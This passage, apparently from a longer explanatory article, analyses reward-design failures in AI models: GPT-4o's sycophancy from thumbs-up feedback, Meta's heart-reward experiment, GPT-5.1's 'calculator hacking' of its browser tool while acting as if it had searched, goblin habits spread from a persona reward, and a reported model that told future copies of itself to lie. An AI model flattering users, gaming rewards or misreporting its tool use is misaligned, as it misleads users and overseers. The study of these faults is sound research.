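OpenAI's A/B tests measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure, so the test gave little independent check on the reward.

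No test in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

The best warning came from expert testers who talked to the model before launch. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

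The company then said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative or the A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first account, the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the reward. Neither account gives the old or new weights.

### A similar reward at three weights

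In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They used the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. No user is present during training to press the button, so they trained a network to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, and used that estimate as a reward in place of an actual press.

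They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and only the weight for predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight for hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
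| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye after each of a series of unclear messages.

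The gain was also small in absolute terms. About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Meanwhile, the average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Before Han and colleagues trained any model on the predictor, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But those versions had not been trained on the predictor's score, so training had not pushed them to exploit its errors. The high correlation therefore did not show that the score would work well as a reward.

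*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a chat model in production, reports that users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that this reproduced the ChatGPT problem. Users also tend to skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. The developers stopped using the predictor as a direct reward and kept it only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

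OpenAI's explanation is plausible because training on approval data pushes models towards pleasantries. However, saying "bye" is a different fault from endorsing someone's anger, and Meta's experiment cannot show how much the thumbs signal contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. Liu and colleagues similarly gave their length reward only to correct answers.

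### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, and its safety report on a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

The reported cause is a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. That would make this case the closest of the three to an ordinary event term with a loose detector. A program can record every tool call without error, but not every call is a useful search, and a model can easily make a call by doing a sum in the browser.

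OpenAI's 2026 research on calculator hacking does not document the bug reported to have caused it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) classifies the behaviour as reward hacking but does not identify the reward. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll) reports that the model learned to call search superficially, which is consistent with the reported cause but does not confirm it.

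### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues were mainly interested in whether OpenAI could have found the behaviour before release. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
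4. Have a grading model count each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, and the audit found calculator hacking. According to the paper, this behaviour had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study and was the only new kind to appear in the ChatGPT conversations the researchers analysed.

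But they ran this audit after the release, when OpenAI already knew about the behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence, because it concerns a single behaviour that was fairly common. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Because a replay keeps the old conversations fixed, a change in what users ask cannot explain a behaviour that appears only in the new model's replies. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. The fault therefore lies in the model or its software, and did not depend on what people were asking in late 2025. But a replay cannot show which part of training produced it.

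### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, a large improvement on GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. Williams and colleagues then found a rate of 35.2 in real use, about three times that of GPT-5.2, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

This was the largest error among the 20 behaviours the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4. The median error across all the study's predictions was a factor of 1.5. The researchers fixed the final forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results, so they could not have adjusted it to fit them.

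To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation itself. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product. That software matters especially for calculator hacking, which consists of misusing a tool.

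Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary of it describes a fix to the training. The behaviour was still present in two releases after GPT-5.1 and was more common in the second. If the bug was the original cause, either some form of the faulty reward remained or the later models picked up the behaviour another way, perhaps from training examples written by earlier models. The published rates are consistent with either explanation.

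### A nerdy personality and its goblins

The third fault did little harm, but OpenAI investigated it most thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the increase when it checked the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for those words to be included in the check.

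The increase did not seem alarming until it became much larger with GPT-5.4. The investigators then found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other ChatGPT responses.

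A playful prompt may bring out playful metaphors in any model, so this does not by itself show that a reward was responsible. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for following the Nerdy style, and the investigators needed to know whether that reward was higher for responses that mentioned the creatures.

### Comparing answers to the same task

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. They then looked at how each reward signal had scored the two groups.

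Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. If a user asks for help with a fantasy game, the answer may mention a goblin and also be easy to write in a nerdy style. A comparison across all tasks would then show a link between goblins and reward even if the word had no effect on the reward.

The Nerdy reward stood out among the signals because, in 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures. We would expect about half if the mentions made no difference. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, so readers cannot judge how strongly the reward favoured these outputs.

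The comparison also doesn't show what raised the reward. An answer with a goblin in it may be more playful in other ways, and the judge may have given it a higher score for that playfulness rather than for the goblin. Training would make goblins more common in either case, as long as they kept appearing in the answers that scored well. The investigators could have distinguished the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a plain word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again, but OpenAI reports no such test.

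### How the habit left the Nerdy condition

The model received the Nerdy reward only when it had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without that prompt. The investigators tracked both rates during training and found that they grew by nearly the same factor, although the rate without the prompt started much lower. This would happen if training raised the word's log-probability by the same amount in every context, because that multiplies a rare word's frequency by the same factor in each.

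OpenAI also describes a slower route, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those examples come from earlier models:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins in more of its rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model imitates them and mentions goblins even more readily.

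The fifth step feeds back into the third. Once the examples contain goblins, a later model can learn the habit without the reward or any training on the Nerdy style. Investigators searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The search also led them to find that the model used raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

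OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins.

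### Goblins in a controlled experiment

In October 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied how such habits spread in small open models (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*). They fine-tuned the models on answers containing the word "Goblin", always with the same system prompt, and then tested them with other prompts.

How far the habit spread depended heavily on the prompt used in training. When a Llama model learned it under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with others, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. When a model learned it under a playful-mentor prompt, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit appeared mostly with the training prompt. This suggests that training under a persona like Nerdy should not by itself spread goblin mentions very far.

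However, if a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average gap for three other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8, and further goblin training under one prompt raised the rate under all of them. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which mentions of goblins enter the general fine-tuning data and later training reinforces them. But the match is loose, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit directly from examples, while ChatGPT first acquired it from a reward.

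They also tested a training penalty for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt, to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. In the Llama model, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer who wants to reward a style for one personality could try the same penalty.

### What the company accounts leave open

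The three rewards stood in for satisfied users, well-researched answers and a playful tone, but each was easier to obtain than what it stood for. Users may approve of bad advice, and a model may call a tool without looking anything up. The link between reward and goal was looser still with the goblins, because nobody had meant to reward a word.

People also noticed two faults that the standard measures did not detect. Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and the goblin investigation began after users complained and a researcher had a hunch. OpenAI says the goblins, unlike most bugs, did not show up as a falling test score or a sudden jump in a training measure.

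The evidence that a specific reward caused the fault is strongest for the goblins, because the investigators compared scores on the same tasks and tracked the habit through training. It is weaker for GPT-4o, where the timing and the return to the old model point to the update as a whole rather than to one reward. For calculator hacking, the published research shows that the behaviour occurred and how often, but it reports the link to a reward without giving evidence for it.

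Only an ablation could show how much of each fault the added reward caused. For GPT-4o, OpenAI named three changes: user feedback (the thumbs signal), memory and fresher data. Testing every combination would take eight training runs, but one run that left out only the thumbs signal would already show a lot. For the goblins, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if the goblins disappear from later models, it will not be clear which measure was necessary.

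The accounts also do not give the weights at which the thumbs signal and the Nerdy reward began to cause trouble, so designers cannot tell from OpenAI's cases whether smaller weights would have been safe. In Meta's experiment, by contrast, a weight of 0.1 did much less damage than 0.3. Comparing weights need not be prohibitively expensive. Han and colleagues report that each of their training runs took one to two days on 256 graphics processors.

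The three cases also can't be used to estimate how often added rewards go wrong, because they include only faults that someone noticed and OpenAI decided to write about. OpenAI uses many reward signals, and these accounts omit those that worked as intended or failed unnoticed.

OpenAI has since changed its policy and now aims to report misbehaviour soon after observing it, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed the problem. Pearl's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (September 2026) reported on six new disclosures, including a model that wrote instructions telling future copies of itself to lie. Readers will therefore hear of more faults, probably with less analysis of their causes. Outsiders can measure some of these behaviours by replaying public conversations, but only the developer can retrain the model without the suspected reward.
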